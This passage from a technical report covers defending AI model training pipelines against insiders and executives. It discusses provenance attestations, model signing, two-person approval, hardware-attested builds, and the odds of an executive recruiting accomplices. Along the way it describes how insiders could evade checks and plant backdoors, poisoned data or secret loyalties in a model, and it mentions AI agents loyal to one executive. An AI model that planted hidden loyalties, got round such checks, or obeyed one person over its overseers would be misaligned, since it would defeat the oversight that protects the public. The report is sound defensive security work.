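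The laboratory therefore needs a separate evaluation attestation. It should contain the digest of the tuned checkpoint, the version of the test suite, the system prompt and other settings, the results, and the date. The evaluation system should sign it with a key that the training platform can't use. Before deployment, the verifier should require an attestation for that exact digest, with passing results on the current tests. This also stops the engineer with the old checkpoint, unless that checkpoint passed the same tests.

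The digest has to come from the weights that the testers ran. If testers enter it by hand, a dishonest tester can test a clean model and attach the results to a different one. The evaluation system should compute the digest as it loads the weights. Testers who can reach the model only through an API can't compute the digest because they don't have access to the weights, so they have to trust whoever operates the API.

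A dishonest tester could also repeat a test until the model passed and sign only the last result. Recording every evaluation when it starts would make the missing results visible.

Converting the tested checkpoint into a serving file can change how the model behaves if it lowers numerical precision. The conversion record links the two but doesn't show that they behave alike. The laboratory could run a shorter set of tests on the serving file and issue an attestation for that file's digest as well.

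### Where the checks should run

SLSA recommends verifying a file in at least one of three ways: when the producer publishes it, when a consumer obtains it, or continuously through a separate monitor. A check at publication doesn't protect against someone who replaces the file in the registry afterwards. CoSAI recommends checking as close to use as possible, ideally just before a machine loads the model from disk into memory.

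It is sensible to check a model both centrally before release and on the serving machines. The central check can examine the whole chain, while the serving machines confirm that they are loading the file that passed. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a central "promotion gate" that allows, quarantines or blocks a model and records each decision. The gate checks signatures and provenance when they are present. The laboratory should also block any model that lacks them, because otherwise an insider could avoid the check by deleting them.

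Signing models is further along in practice than checking their signatures. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcement on the serving side remained manual. It describes an add-on for Kubernetes, a common system for running services on a cluster, that inserts a signature check into jobs with a particular label. If jobs without the label can still start, an insider who can remove the label can skip the check. The laboratory's cluster should refuse to run any production model without a signature check.

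Such an add-on checks the file before the serving program starts, so someone with write access to the storage could replace the file after the check and before it is loaded. The serving program can close this gap by computing the digest from the same bytes it loads into memory. Hashing an 800-gigabyte file at one gigabyte per second would take about 13 minutes. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* library describes hashing parts of a file separately, and hashing eight parts in parallel would take under two minutes if the storage could keep up.

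The machines must also check anything they add to the weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a deployment may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs, and that current systems can't both attest to the combination and verify each part efficiently. A small adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the main file's approved digest. The simplest rule is to refuse every adapter that lacks its own provenance and to evaluate each permitted combination.

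A check on the serving machines doesn't reliably stop the people who administer them, since they may be able to switch it off. A monitor that someone else controls could detect an unapproved model, but only after the model had started serving customers, and someone would have to act on the alert.

### Who may change the expectations

SLSA describes three ways to set expectations. With "trust on first use", the verifier accepts the first version of a package and flags later differences. This would be risky for a new model, because an insider involved in the first run could determine what counted as normal. The source repository can also define the expectations, but then the engineers who change the training code can help change the acceptance rules. Finally, the producer can set the expectations separately and protect them against changes by one person.

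The laboratory should use this last option and keep the expectations in a separate protected repository. Its two maintainers would have to approve each other's changes. If either is ill or on holiday, however, urgent changes can't be approved, and staff may create an emergency bypass that one person can use. It is safer to add a third maintainer, preferably someone who doesn't launch training runs.

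Review won't help if somebody can edit the database that the serving machines consult. The approved expectations should therefore carry a signature that the machines check, and a machine should refuse any version older than the last one it used. Otherwise, an insider could restore an earlier, looser version whose signature is still valid. The root of trust needs the same protection, because anyone who can add a signing key to it can approve their own builder.

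An insider might also loosen the expectations for an hour, release a model, and then restore them. Recording a digest of the expectations used for each decision would let an investigator later find when they were loosened.

### Summaries that keep the details private

A provenance record can reveal a company's repository names and the structure of its training runs. SLSA allows a verifier to issue a verification summary attestation that can be shared in place of the full records. The verifier checks those records, then signs a short statement with the artifact's digest and name, the policy applied, the result and the levels the artifact met. Listing the records examined is optional, so a customer can learn that the serving file met Build L3 without seeing the configuration or the data.

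Summaries are also useful inside the laboratory, because a central verifier can follow the whole chain once, and each serving machine then needs only the summary and the file. The machine must check the name in the summary as well as the digest. If the laboratory keeps a research model without safety training, with its own valid summary, an engineer could substitute that model and its summary for the production ones. The signature and digest would both be correct, so the machine could detect the swap only by checking the name.

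The artifact's level doesn't cover its dependencies, so a summary has an optional field that counts the dependencies at each level. If the field is absent, the verifier makes no claim about them. Customers should ask for that count and ask whether the verifier checked the evaluation results. The laboratory can show that check with a custom value beside the SLSA levels.

Even a detailed summary has limited value to customers who use the model through an API. They never receive the file, so they can't compare its digest with the one in the summary. They have to trust the laboratory, unless outsiders can inspect the serving machines.

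### What a public log can show

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them unnoticed. The log's software computes a single root hash from all the entries, so altering an old entry changes the hash, and anyone who saved the earlier root hash can detect the change. SLSA recommends publishing a hash of each attestation in such a log, with a pointer to where the attestation is stored.

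Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works for models. The training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into the log. Sigstore says it aims to help companies monitor signing, so that "a rogue insider" can't release a model under the company's name.

This works well against an engineer who signs an unofficial model, provided that someone at the company compares the log with the company's list of releases. Verifiers must also reject models that have no log entry, because otherwise an insider could avoid detection by signing a model without logging it.

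The log can't show whether a signed statement is true. If an administrator gets the control plane to sign a false record, the log entry for that record looks like any other, with the right identity and a plausible time. The log still makes the false record harder to withdraw or backdate, which could help an investigation that began for another reason.

Published entries could also show competitors when a large run started and how often it stopped, because even entries that contain only hashes have timestamps and signing identities. A secretive laboratory could instead keep a private log and publish only its root hash once a day. Outsiders would then see almost nothing about the training, but the laboratory couldn't rewrite older entries without contradicting the published hashes.

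### Google's proposal, model signing and Atlas

In October 2023, Google proposed applying SLSA to models without extending it. Signing a model after training would show that users had the file its trainer uploaded. SLSA provenance would also cover a compromised training process or source repository, which a signature alone does not. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. It suggested existing build services such as GitHub Actions for models that could train without specialized accelerators. Google's own experimental provenance tools supported only smaller models.

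The signing half of the proposal advanced faster. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a stable library in April 2025 and advised developers to sign during training, then check the signature at upload, at deployment and whenever the model is used as an input to another model. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a standard signature format. An OMS signature covers a list of files and their hashes, and is stored separately so nobody has to repackage the model. Companies can sign with Sigstore's short-lived certificates or their own keys. Details such as the sources of the training data were left for later versions.

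OMS can therefore expose changes made after signing, but not earlier ones. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing it at both points. If the laboratory signed only at publication, its signature could cover weights that somebody had already swapped.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system meant to cover the whole process and detect tampering by compute providers, including their insiders, by model hubs, and by the producers themselves. The pipeline runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware measures the software in this area, and Atlas uses a key generated there to sign a record of each step's inputs and outputs. Each record includes hashes of the earlier records it depends on. The records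 go into a transparency log, and a verifier compares the measurements with known good values.

This design could stop some of the false records that pass SLSA's checks. An administrator who altered the measured software would change its measurement, and the verifier would reject the result. The administrator would then have to defeat the hardware or get the altered measurement approved. But Atlas does not address physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by observing how the hardware behaves. It also trusts the operators of the log and the verifier, who in the laboratory would work for the same company as the administrator.

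The prototype slowed training by less than 8% in every test, mostly because of the time needed to create the records. Caching cut verification time by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, and a model that ranks search results, with base versions of about two billion parameters. Intel processors provided the prototype's hardware protection, and the researchers list support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators as a remaining difficulty. Most training of large models runs on such accelerators, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much protection would slow a run on 1,000 of them.

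## Limiting what build-platform administrators can do alone

The six administrators can get the verifier to accept a false record, and no SLSA level restricts them. An assessor therefore has to turn SLSA's questions for platform operators into tests that a platform can fail.

### A procedure for assessing administrators

The questions can be arranged as four steps.

1. List every route by which an employee could influence a build or its provenance. SLSA's examples are physical access, terminal access and access to cryptographic secrets. It also divides the platform into external parameters, control plane, build environments, caches and output storage. Asking who can change each part turns up routes that people forget, such as a shared cache.
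2. Count the people who can use each route. The count should come from the systems' own access lists, because job titles go out of date. It should include anyone who can grant the access, for example by resetting an administrator's password.
3. Name the control on each route. Note whether it prevents abuse or only detects it, and who can switch it off.
4. Ask for evidence that the control works. The best evidence is a test in which an administrator tries the forbidden action alone, on a job that doesn't matter, while the assessor watches.

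A few of SLSA's questions are easy to skip but useful here: whether the control plane ever fails to generate provenance for a completed build, how the operator tracks the control plane's own software and configuration, how the operator plans to respond if someone steals the signing key, and how often anyone tests that plan.

Suppose an assessor applies the procedure to the fictional laboratory and finds the following.

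| Route | People who can use it | Control | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a machine during a training run | 9: the administrators and three engineers who once shared the night shifts | A command log on the cluster | An administrator logs in and deletes the entry |
| Change the program that writes provenance | 6 | Two administrators review each change in the repository | An administrator installs an unreviewed version directly |
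| Use the signing key | 6 | A hardware module holds the key and never reveals it | An administrator gets the module to sign an invented record |
| Edit the setup script for training machines | 6 | None | No test needed |
| Replace a stored checkpoint or a cached dataset | 8: the administrators and two engineers who manage storage | A digest check before each segment | The check stops an altered checkpoint but misses an altered cache |
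| Add someone to the administrators' group | 7: the administrators and an engineer who manages staff accounts | An automatic email about each change | The email goes only to the administrators |

The laboratory thought six people could interfere with a build, but the access lists show 12. It could truthfully name a control for five of the six rows, but only the digest check stopped anything. Written answers to SLSA's questions would have made the laboratory's controls look much better than these results do.

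SLSA lets an operator that hires an auditor keep such a table private. It says only that the operator should repeat the certification and publish the outcome. A customer could therefore read that an auditor had certified the platform at Build L3 and never learn that each of six people could use the signing key alone.

The laboratory can fairly withhold the full table because it would help an attacker. It could still publish how many people are on each route, who ran the tests, and when they ran them. Customers should ask for at least these details.

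### How Google limits its own staff

The most direct remedy is to divide the administrators' authority so that none of them can act alone. According to its account of its production controls, last updated in June 2024, Google tries to eliminate "unilateral" access to its most critical services, even in emergencies. It calls access unilateral if a person can get it without approval from another authorized individual.

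Most administrative work goes through a safe proxy, a program that runs commands from a fixed set on a person's behalf. Harmless commands, such as checking how much memory a service uses, need no approval. Deleting data or shutting down a service needs a second person's approval. If the proxy isn't enough, an employee can request temporary membership in the role that runs the service. Another authorized person must approve the request, and the membership typically lasts less than a day.

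Google is stricter about shell access, which lets a person run almost any command on a machine. Most employees have none on production machines. A few low-level infrastructure teams still have it, but they need approval, and the system records the whole session.

These rules were meant to prevent accidents as well as improve security. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) begins with outages caused by typing errors, faulty configuration files and tests accidentally run on live systems, then adds malicious insiders as a further risk. A laboratory could make the same case to its administrators, since they may resent being treated as suspects but will probably accept a rule that stops a tired colleague from deleting a checkpoint.

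The other half of the arrangement controls which software may run. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, updated in May 2024, describes a check at deployment. Each service has a policy specifying the code and configuration it may run, and changing the policy requires a reviewed code change. The cluster's central controller gives a job its credentials only if the job meets the policy, even when the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. A second process rechecks running jobs at least once a day.

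Both systems have exceptions. In an emergency, a developer can override the deployment check and run unreviewed code, but must give a justification. The system then saves a reference to a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Some services can opt out of the check with an adequate reason. One person can still get shell access alone if a failure has locked everyone out. Google stores the keys for that case offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and records every session.

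The exception that matters most to an AI developer is iterative development of machine learning code, which Google lists among the cases that don't suit human review before deployment. Google says it uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them. The record of Binary Authorization for Borg is therefore good evidence that two-person control works for production services, but weak evidence that it works for research on models.

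Google wrote both accounts, and neither gives figures for how often people use the exceptions. Google also says some services need more time to adopt the latest controls.

### Two-person control with six administrators

The laboratory can copy the main parts of this arrangement on a small scale, possibly without modifying its scheduler. In a chapter on managing production systems, Google notes that proxies also work with closed-source products from other companies, because the proxy controls what reaches the product. The proxy gives the laboratory a single place to require approval and record who did what.

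If any two administrators can approve an action, a dishonest one needs only one accomplice among five close colleagues. Colleagues also approve each other's requests out of courtesy, particularly late at night. An approver from outside the group would be better, but few people at the laboratory understand the cluster well enough to recognize when a plausible request should be refused. One of the three engineers who used to share the night shifts might be suitable, once the laboratory has removed that engineer's old access.

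The rule also means administrators lose more sleep, because having two on call at a time instead of one puts each on call every third week instead of every sixth. The laboratory can limit the burden by automating routine work, as Meta did with most restarts of Llama 3. In the 60-day run described earlier, software handles the 138 restarts after failures, so administrators should rarely need to log in. Google describes this approach as demanding because it requires extensive automation, new interfaces and approval systems that keep working when other systems fail.

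A hardware module that never reveals the signing key prevents an administrator from copying it and forging records elsewhere for years. But the module signs whatever the control plane sends, so an administrator who can change the control plane can forge records without copying the key. The laboratory could require two people to approve each signature, since 168 records in 60 days is only about three a day, but the approvers couldn't tell whether a record was true. Two-person approval is more useful for changes to the software that writes the records. Only an automatic deployment system should be able to install that software, and only in a version that two people have approved.

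The laboratory should also send its logs, as they are written, to a system that the six administrators can't alter, with an alarm if the entries stop. Google warns that detection based on recorded shell commands is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". For example, an administrator could hide a harmful step in a long script with an ordinary name. Records from a proxy are easier to read because the proxy accepts only known commands. Google's security team reviews every grant of access to the most critical services, which is possible because there are so few.

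Detection is still worthwhile because, as at Build L2, the prospect of discovery can deter employees. In *The Chromium Chronicle #23*, Mukherjee (2021) describes the goal for the build platform for Google's Chrome browser as ensuring that no single person can compromise a build undetected.

### Who controls the approval system

Two-person approval only works if administrators can't remove the requirement. For source control, one edition of SLSA's threat list says that a change to the controls should need its own review. If repository administrators can bypass a rule, the list suggests forbidding bypasses or moving the rule to the organization level, where those administrators can't edit it.

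The laboratory can apply the same idea to its cluster by putting the approval system and the log outside the administrators' control. Other people would then have to administer both. Giving that job to the two people who maintain the verifier's expectations would add to the power they already have to approve a different builder. A company of 49 has few other independent people, but it could pay an outside firm to run the log, since running the log takes less knowledge of the cluster than handling approvals.

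With this arrangement, the laboratory has to trust that no two people with approval rights will collude, rather than trusting each administrator separately. It also has to trust whoever administers the approval system, because that person can switch the control off. An executive who can give orders to both groups is a separate problem.

The laboratory also needs an emergency route in case the approval system fails during an expensive training run. Google's lockout key is a reasonable model, but the laboratory can add a safeguard suited to training. Before anyone uses the emergency key, the maintainers of the expectations should suspend the cluster's signing key in the verifier's root of trust. Training can continue, but the verifier will reject every record signed after that point. Once someone has read the session transcript and reinstalled the control plane from reviewed code, the cluster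 can receive a new signing key. The laboratory should then restart from the last checkpoint before the emergency, unless the transcript is clearly harmless.

### Rebuilding on a second platform

Under two-person control, the evidence still comes from inside the platform. An alternative is to repeat the build somewhere else and compare the results. SLSA calls a build reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives bit-for-bit identical output. It calls the build "verified reproducible" if two or more independent platforms have corroborated the provenance. A dishonest administrator would then need an accomplice on the other platform.

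SLSA accepts rebuilding on a second, independent platform as one way to meet its Build requirements but doesn't require it, and gives several reasons. Rebuilding doesn't help against bad source code or bad dependencies, because both platforms will build from the same bad inputs, such as a poisoned dataset. The platforms also have to be independent. If both run the same pipeline software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can compromise both. For closed-source software, the owner must either show the source to several outside rebuilders, which SLSA calls "unacceptable in many cases", or develop several independent rebuilders in-house, which it calls "likely prohibitively expensive".

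An AI company that guards its training code has the same problem. A second cluster run by the same six administrators would add almost no protection. The company could split the administrators into two groups of three, each with access to only one cluster, but both clusters would probably run the same scheduler.

Getting identical output from repeated builds is hard even for ordinary programs, because timestamps, file order and folder location can all change the result. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of Debian packages that weren't reproducible fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 one.

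According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a rebuilder needs the full set of build tools, a deterministic environment, and about as much computing power as the original build. The last two are hard to provide for large training runs. Repeating the laboratory's pretraining run would occupy 1,000 accelerators for another 60 days. The result would probably also have a different digest, because accelerators working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding differences grow over millions of steps. The comparison would then have to tolerate small differences, and an insider could try to keep a change small enough to pass.

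Repeating only part of the run takes less compute. The laboratory's pretraining run has 168 segments, which average 8.6 hours each. A second team could rerun five segments chosen at random with about 3% of the compute used for the whole run. If an administrator had tampered with 20 segments, the team would have a 47% chance of picking at least one of them. If the administrator had tampered with only one, the chance would be 3%. Since 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, the administrator may need to tamper with only one segment. These odds also assume that the team can distinguish tampering from ordinary rounding differences.

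Format conversion is much better suited to rebuilding, because it can produce an identical file each time if the laboratory makes the conversion program deterministic. Two groups of administrators could each convert the tuned checkpoint on their own machines, and the verifier could require both to report the same digest. That would stop one administrator from altering the weights after the evaluation.

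The verifier then has to trust that at least one group is honest and that the groups share no exploitable flaw. The people who maintain the expectations can disable the control by accepting a single result, and they may feel pressure to do so if the second machine breaks down the night before a release.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the build

A third method uses trusted execution environments, the hardware protection that Atlas also relies on, to give the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the administrators. Hugenroth and colleagues call builds made this way "attestable".

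1. The host machine starts a fresh, protected virtual machine from a public image, and the hardware measures that image.
2. A small program in the virtual machine, called the Enclave Client, opens a sandbox for the build. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash.
3. The Enclave Client accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs. From then on, it treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
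4. When the build finishes, the sandbox reports the hash of the output.
5. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's measurement, the source hash and the output hash. The statement goes into a transparency log, and the host destroys the virtual machine.

The adversaries in this design include a privileged employee, in the laboratory an administrator, who can control the host machine or the software that runs its virtual machines. The administrator can stop the build but, as in Atlas, can't alter the measured software without detection. The sandbox protects against the build itself, because the hardware check covers only what was present at startup and malicious code in the project could otherwise rewrite the record from inside.

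Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud with eleven programs, including the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang. Building all eleven one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary machine and 1 hour 34 minutes on the protected one, which is 14% longer. A stronger sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. Each build also took about 42 seconds to start. The researchers checked the protocol with a formal verification tool and found no way to violate the properties they specified without detection, assuming that the hardware was sound and the verifier carried out its checks.

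*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a newer tool that fits more directly into SLSA. It writes ordinary SLSA 1.2 provenance inside a protected virtual machine and puts the document's digest into the hardware's signed report. The report replaces the platform's own signature, so there is no signing key for an administrator to misuse. Arko and Asad treat administrators' access through software as untrusted. Both work for the company that develops Kettle, and others need to test their claim that verifiers no longer have to trust the operators.

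The laboratory's setup script runs after startup, so the measurement would not cover it unless the laboratory made it part of the image. The laboratory would also have to disable remote logins and make the measured program check the data and the starting checkpoint against their digests. Without all three steps, an administrator could change the run without changing the measurement.

### What an outsider can check

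A measurement is a string of characters, and checking it requires knowing the correct string. Lilly (2026), in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, argues that a measurement is meaningful only if others can reproduce it independently by rebuilding the system from published source code. Kettle's developers make their image reproducible for the same reason. Exact repetition is therefore necessary for the small image that supervises the build, but not for the build itself.

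This is harder when the code is secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a build in which the source code and the output both stay private. The verifier receives only their digests and a signed statement that the source code produced the output. The program that performs the build must be public, either as reproducible source code or as a downloadable file. A customer of the laboratory could then confirm that the program that runs the training was built from code with a particular digest. The customer could not learn from the digest what that code does, so an auditor would still need to read the code and confirm that it matches the digest.

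With attested execution, the verifier trusts the hardware manufacturer, the people who wrote the measured image and whoever decides which measurements are acceptable. In the laboratory, the two maintainers of the expectations make that decision. They can defeat the control by approving a bad measurement or by accepting records without any attestation. An administrator can't forge an attestation but can make the protected machines fail repeatedly until the maintainers give in and accept records without one. An outside customer with its own verifier could refuse to follow the maintainers' decision. Physical access to the machines weakens the protection, so the laboratory still has to control who can reach them.

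Hardware flaws are a bigger problem for models than for software. Hugenroth and colleagues note that the signed statement includes the version of the processor's internal software, so a verifier can later reject everything built on a version with a known flaw. Developers can then rebuild their programs in minutes or hours, but the laboratory would need another 60 days and 1,000 accelerators to replace its base checkpoint. It would be tempted to keep the model and argue that nobody had exploited the flaw.

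### SLSA's draft track for build environments

SLSA version 1.2 does not require attested hardware. The working draft's Build Environment track has a chapter on attesting build environments, but SLSA warns that the draft "may be modified, replaced, or discarded at any time", so a company can't yet claim a level in this track under a published version of the specification.

The draft also introduces "verified properties", which would let a company make claims about individual controls that don't fit into a level. A laboratory might one day use such a property to state that two people must approve all access to its cluster. Customers would then have a standard place to look for the claim, but a dishonest platform could still make it falsely.

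### Whether this works for training

Like the Atlas tests, the tests of attestable builds used no attested accelerators and provide little evidence about large training runs. The largest protected machine in Hugenroth and colleagues' experiments had 16 virtual processors and 64 gibibytes of memory, and it compiled software. The 14% overhead would add more than eight days to a 60-day pretraining run, but the real figure could be much lower or higher because training depends mostly on accelerators and the network between them.

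Attestation also has to cover every accelerator in a large run, because the machines constantly combine their updates to the model and one unprotected machine could send altered values that affect every other copy. The laboratory would need to protect all 1,000 accelerators, the machines that control them and the traffic between them, and the system would have to check all of this again after each of the 167 restarts. At 42 seconds per restart, starting the protected machines would add only about two hours to the run, but finding out why one accelerator had failed its check could take far longer.

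Until someone demonstrates this at scale, the laboratory can protect smaller parts of the pipeline, such as format conversion, which can run on ordinary processors. The laboratory's 5-terabyte checkpoint is more than 70 times the memory of that largest protected machine, so the program would have to convert the weights piece by piece. If the conversion is reproducible, the laboratory can also run it on protected machines from two manufacturers, an arrangement Hugenroth and colleagues propose for software. The verifier then needs only one of the manufacturers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which.

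The program that writes and signs provenance is another good candidate for a protected machine, because it is small and needs no accelerators. An administrator could then no longer change it or use its key unnoticed. But the program would still depend on data from the training machines, so an administrator with access to those machines could feed it false information. For pretraining, the laboratory therefore has to rely mainly on two-person approval, with a log that the administrators can't alter. It should use protected machines to secure the records and the last steps before release.

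## Judging the controls when the adversary is an executive

Two-person approval stops any one administrator from forging a training record, but at the fictional laboratory everyone who approves a request works for the same chief executive. An executive who wanted to put a hidden behaviour into the released model could go about it in three ways:

- using their own access, without anyone's help;
- secretly pressuring or recruiting employees who have the access;
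- changing the company's rules openly until they permit the change.

An executive who acts alone faces the same SLSA requirements as any other user. If the executive recruits staff, that is collusion, which SLSA does not address. An executive can also change the rules openly without violating any SLSA requirement.

### Acting alone

SLSA's roles depend on permissions, not rank. A chief executive with no account on the cluster can do less than a junior engineer who has one, and a chief executive with an ordinary engineer's account faces the same review, isolation and checks as other engineers.

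Executives may have more access than their jobs require. A founder who wrote the first training code may still own the repository, and the person who opened the company's cloud account may still be able to reset everyone else's password. An assessor should check the access lists for executives and look for old accounts that an executive could recover.

SLSA's existing "untrusted person" role suits an executive. Someone in this role may be able to read the source and to propose or review changes, but can't approve them or perform privileged actions. Giving the chief executive this role has almost no downside for the laboratory, and it makes collusion harder. At Source L4, an untrusted executive needs two accomplices to get a change approved, rather than the one a trusted executive would need.

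### How rank weakens the other controls

The laboratory is the producer, the platform operator and the verifier, and its chief executive can promote, reassign or dismiss everyone involved. Keeping the six administrators separate from the two people who maintain the expectations protects the laboratory from either group, but it gives much less protection against the chief executive, who has authority over both.

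An assessor can test each two-person control by finding the lowest-ranking manager to whom both people report. That manager can put pressure on both of them, so the laboratory shouldn't rely on the control against that manager or anyone higher up. Choosing approvers from different departments makes their shared manager more senior, but everyone within one company ultimately reports to the chief executive.

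SLSA suggests more senior reviewers as one defence against collusion. Against an executive, this could backfire because senior staff usually work more closely with the executive and have more to gain from staying on good terms. But a senior employee who refuses is harder to dismiss quietly.

The deterrence behind Build L2 can also work in reverse. When the chief executive asks an employee to tamper with a record, the employee risks their job by refusing. Employees who own shares may also worry that reporting the request would lower the share price. The threat of prosecution still discourages tampering, because an executive can't promise that nobody will go to prison, even if they offer to pay for a lawyer.

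### The chance of finding an accomplice

Suppose the executive approaches employees one at a time. Each person agrees with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise refuses but stays silent. Let P be the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports, with no limit on the number of approaches. Either the first person agrees, or the first person stays silent and the executive is back at the start. Therefore:

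P = a + (1 − a − r)P, which gives P = a / (a + r).

An ordinary engineer looking for an accomplice might face colleagues with a = 0.02 and r = 0.5, and so have about a 4% chance of finding one. An executive who controls people's careers might find that more of them agree and far fewer report. With a = 0.2 and r = 0.05, the chance is 80%. These values are invented, but they show how much the chance depends on the ratio of a to r.

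Only a limited number of people would be useful accomplices, and with n candidates, the chance of recruiting one is a / (a + r) × (1 − (1 − a − r)ⁿ). The table below starts with the 46 people who could forge a training record without SLSA's protections, then the six who still could under Build L3. In the last row, two administrators must approve the relevant actions, so the adversary needs two accomplices.

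| Accomplices needed | a = 0.02, r = 0.5 | a = 0.2, r = 0.05 | a = 0.02, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 46 people | 4% | 80% | 28% |
| One of six administrators | 4% | 66% | 10% |
| Two of six administrators | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% |

In the middle column, two-person approval reduces the executive's chance of secretly altering the model from 66% to 30%. That is a large improvement, but few companies would accept a 30% risk.

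The last column describes employees who are just as unwilling to help as the engineer's colleagues, but only one in ten of their reports reaches someone who acts on it. With 46 possible accomplices, this raises the adversary's chance from 4% to 28%. A way to report the chief executive to someone the chief executive can't dismiss is therefore a security control, and probably an inexpensive one.

With the values used for the executive, three-quarters of the people approached refuse and say nothing. If the executive can approach any number of people, an average of three such people will know about the plan by the time it succeeds or someone reports it. They could become witnesses later, particularly after they leave the company.

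The model assumes that people decide independently, that everyone has the same a and r, that one report ends the attempt, and that accomplices never change their minds. A real executive would start with the people most likely to agree, or hire someone suitable, so the true chance of success could be higher. It could also be lower, because one person's refusal may encourage others to speak up.

The model also assumes that people recognize an improper request. An executive could tell an administrator that a confidential customer needs a special version of the AI model, or that the false record is part of a security test. If the administrator believes the story, they will see nothing to report, and a second approver told the same story may believe it too. The laboratory could counter this by forbidding anyone to sign a record they know is inaccurate, for any reason, and by requiring security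 tests to use a separate key that the verifier rejects.

### Changing the rules openly

SLSA leaves the process for creating new source revisions "solely" to the organization that owns the repository. In most companies, the chief executive can make such decisions on the organization's behalf, so an executive may not need to break any rules.

Some rule changes are visible from outside. If the executive orders staff to switch off two-party review, the source control system has to stop issuing the two-party review claim for later revisions. A customer who requires that claim would then reject the next model.

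Other rule changes leave the claims intact. Suppose the laboratory's chief executive announces a confidential project with its own protected repository for post-training code. The executive authorizes two loyal engineers as its only trusted persons, and they approve each other's changes. The maintainers of the expectations follow instructions and add the repository to the approved list for the production model. The cluster runs the training job and records it accurately. The resulting model can meet Build L3 and come from source that meets L4, even though the two engineers have trained it to favour the executive.

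The executive could also keep a claim and change what it means. SLSA leaves it entirely to an organization to define its own source properties, so a property that once meant "an expert in this part of the code approved the change" could come to mean that someone on the executive's list approved it. A customer could notice the difference by comparing the old and new versions of the required documentation, but software that only checks for the property's name would not detect it.

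A company can't forbid such changes, because executives have good reasons to create repositories, reorganize teams and appoint new reviewers. It can require advance notice and the consent of someone who doesn't report to the executive. The changes that need this protection are fairly rare. They are changes to who counts as a trusted person for production code, which repositories and builders the verifier accepts, and what each control means.

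### Models that are loyal to one person

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes why a leader might want to alter a model. It argues that very capable AI could allow a small group to seize power, and it identifies three risk factors: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

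An executive could openly make a model loyal, for example by adding a line to the grading rubric that rewards obedience to the chief executive. If two engineers approved the line, it would satisfy Source L4, though the history would at least show who wrote and approved it.

A secret loyalty would have to get past reviewers and testers. An accomplice might try to pass it on through harmless-looking data, although the subliminal learning experiments don't show that this would work for a complex loyalty. Complete provenance would help an auditor who suspected such a loyalty by narrowing the search to the datasets, starting checkpoints and interventions that went into the model.

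SLSA can't detect when an executive keeps the laboratory's strongest model for exclusive personal use. The executive hasn't tampered with the model, so its provenance and evaluation results can all be accurate.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Their scenario depends on AI surpassing people at tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, so it will seem more urgent to readers who expect that sooner.

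AI agents loyal to the chief executive would also undermine the controls on the build platform. Automating the administrators' work reduces the number of people who can tamper with a run, but if the agents that replace them obey the executive, the executive no longer has to recruit anyone. In the model above, *a* would be close to 1 and *r* close to 0. The laboratory should therefore make sure that its agents can't approve actions that require a second person, and that they report improper requests to someone other than the executive.

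### How SLSA still makes an executive's task harder

SLSA changes what the executive has to ask for. Without provenance, the executive could ask a storage engineer to replace one file with another, which sounds routine. If a verifier checks every model's provenance, the executive needs someone to sign a false record or add an unfamiliar repository to the approved list. Employees are more likely to recognize these requests as improper, so fewer should agree and more should report them.

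SLSA also makes a secret change harder to hide. A false training record has to agree with the scheduler's logs, the storage logs and the record of the next segment, and any mismatch gives an investigator a lead. If the executive changes the rules openly, the records should be accurate. They will show when somebody created the new repository, who received approval rights, and which training run used the code, so the executive will find it hard to deny what happened, though they may be able to explain it.

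An executive could order staff to delete these records, using a legal or privacy request as a pretext. The laboratory therefore needs a copy that nobody under the executive's command can delete.

### What an outsider would have to control

Someone outside the executive's command could hold the verifier's root of trust, its expectations, or the log. An outsider who has to approve changes to the root of trust or the expectations can stop a model before release, while one who keeps only the log can show afterwards what happened.

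For any of these arrangements, an assessor should find out who can dismiss the outsider, whether the outsider sees the original records or only the company's summary, and what happens after the outsider objects. An outside firm offers little protection if the chief executive can replace it next month or if its objections have no effect on the release.

### Board committees and auditors under the White House accord

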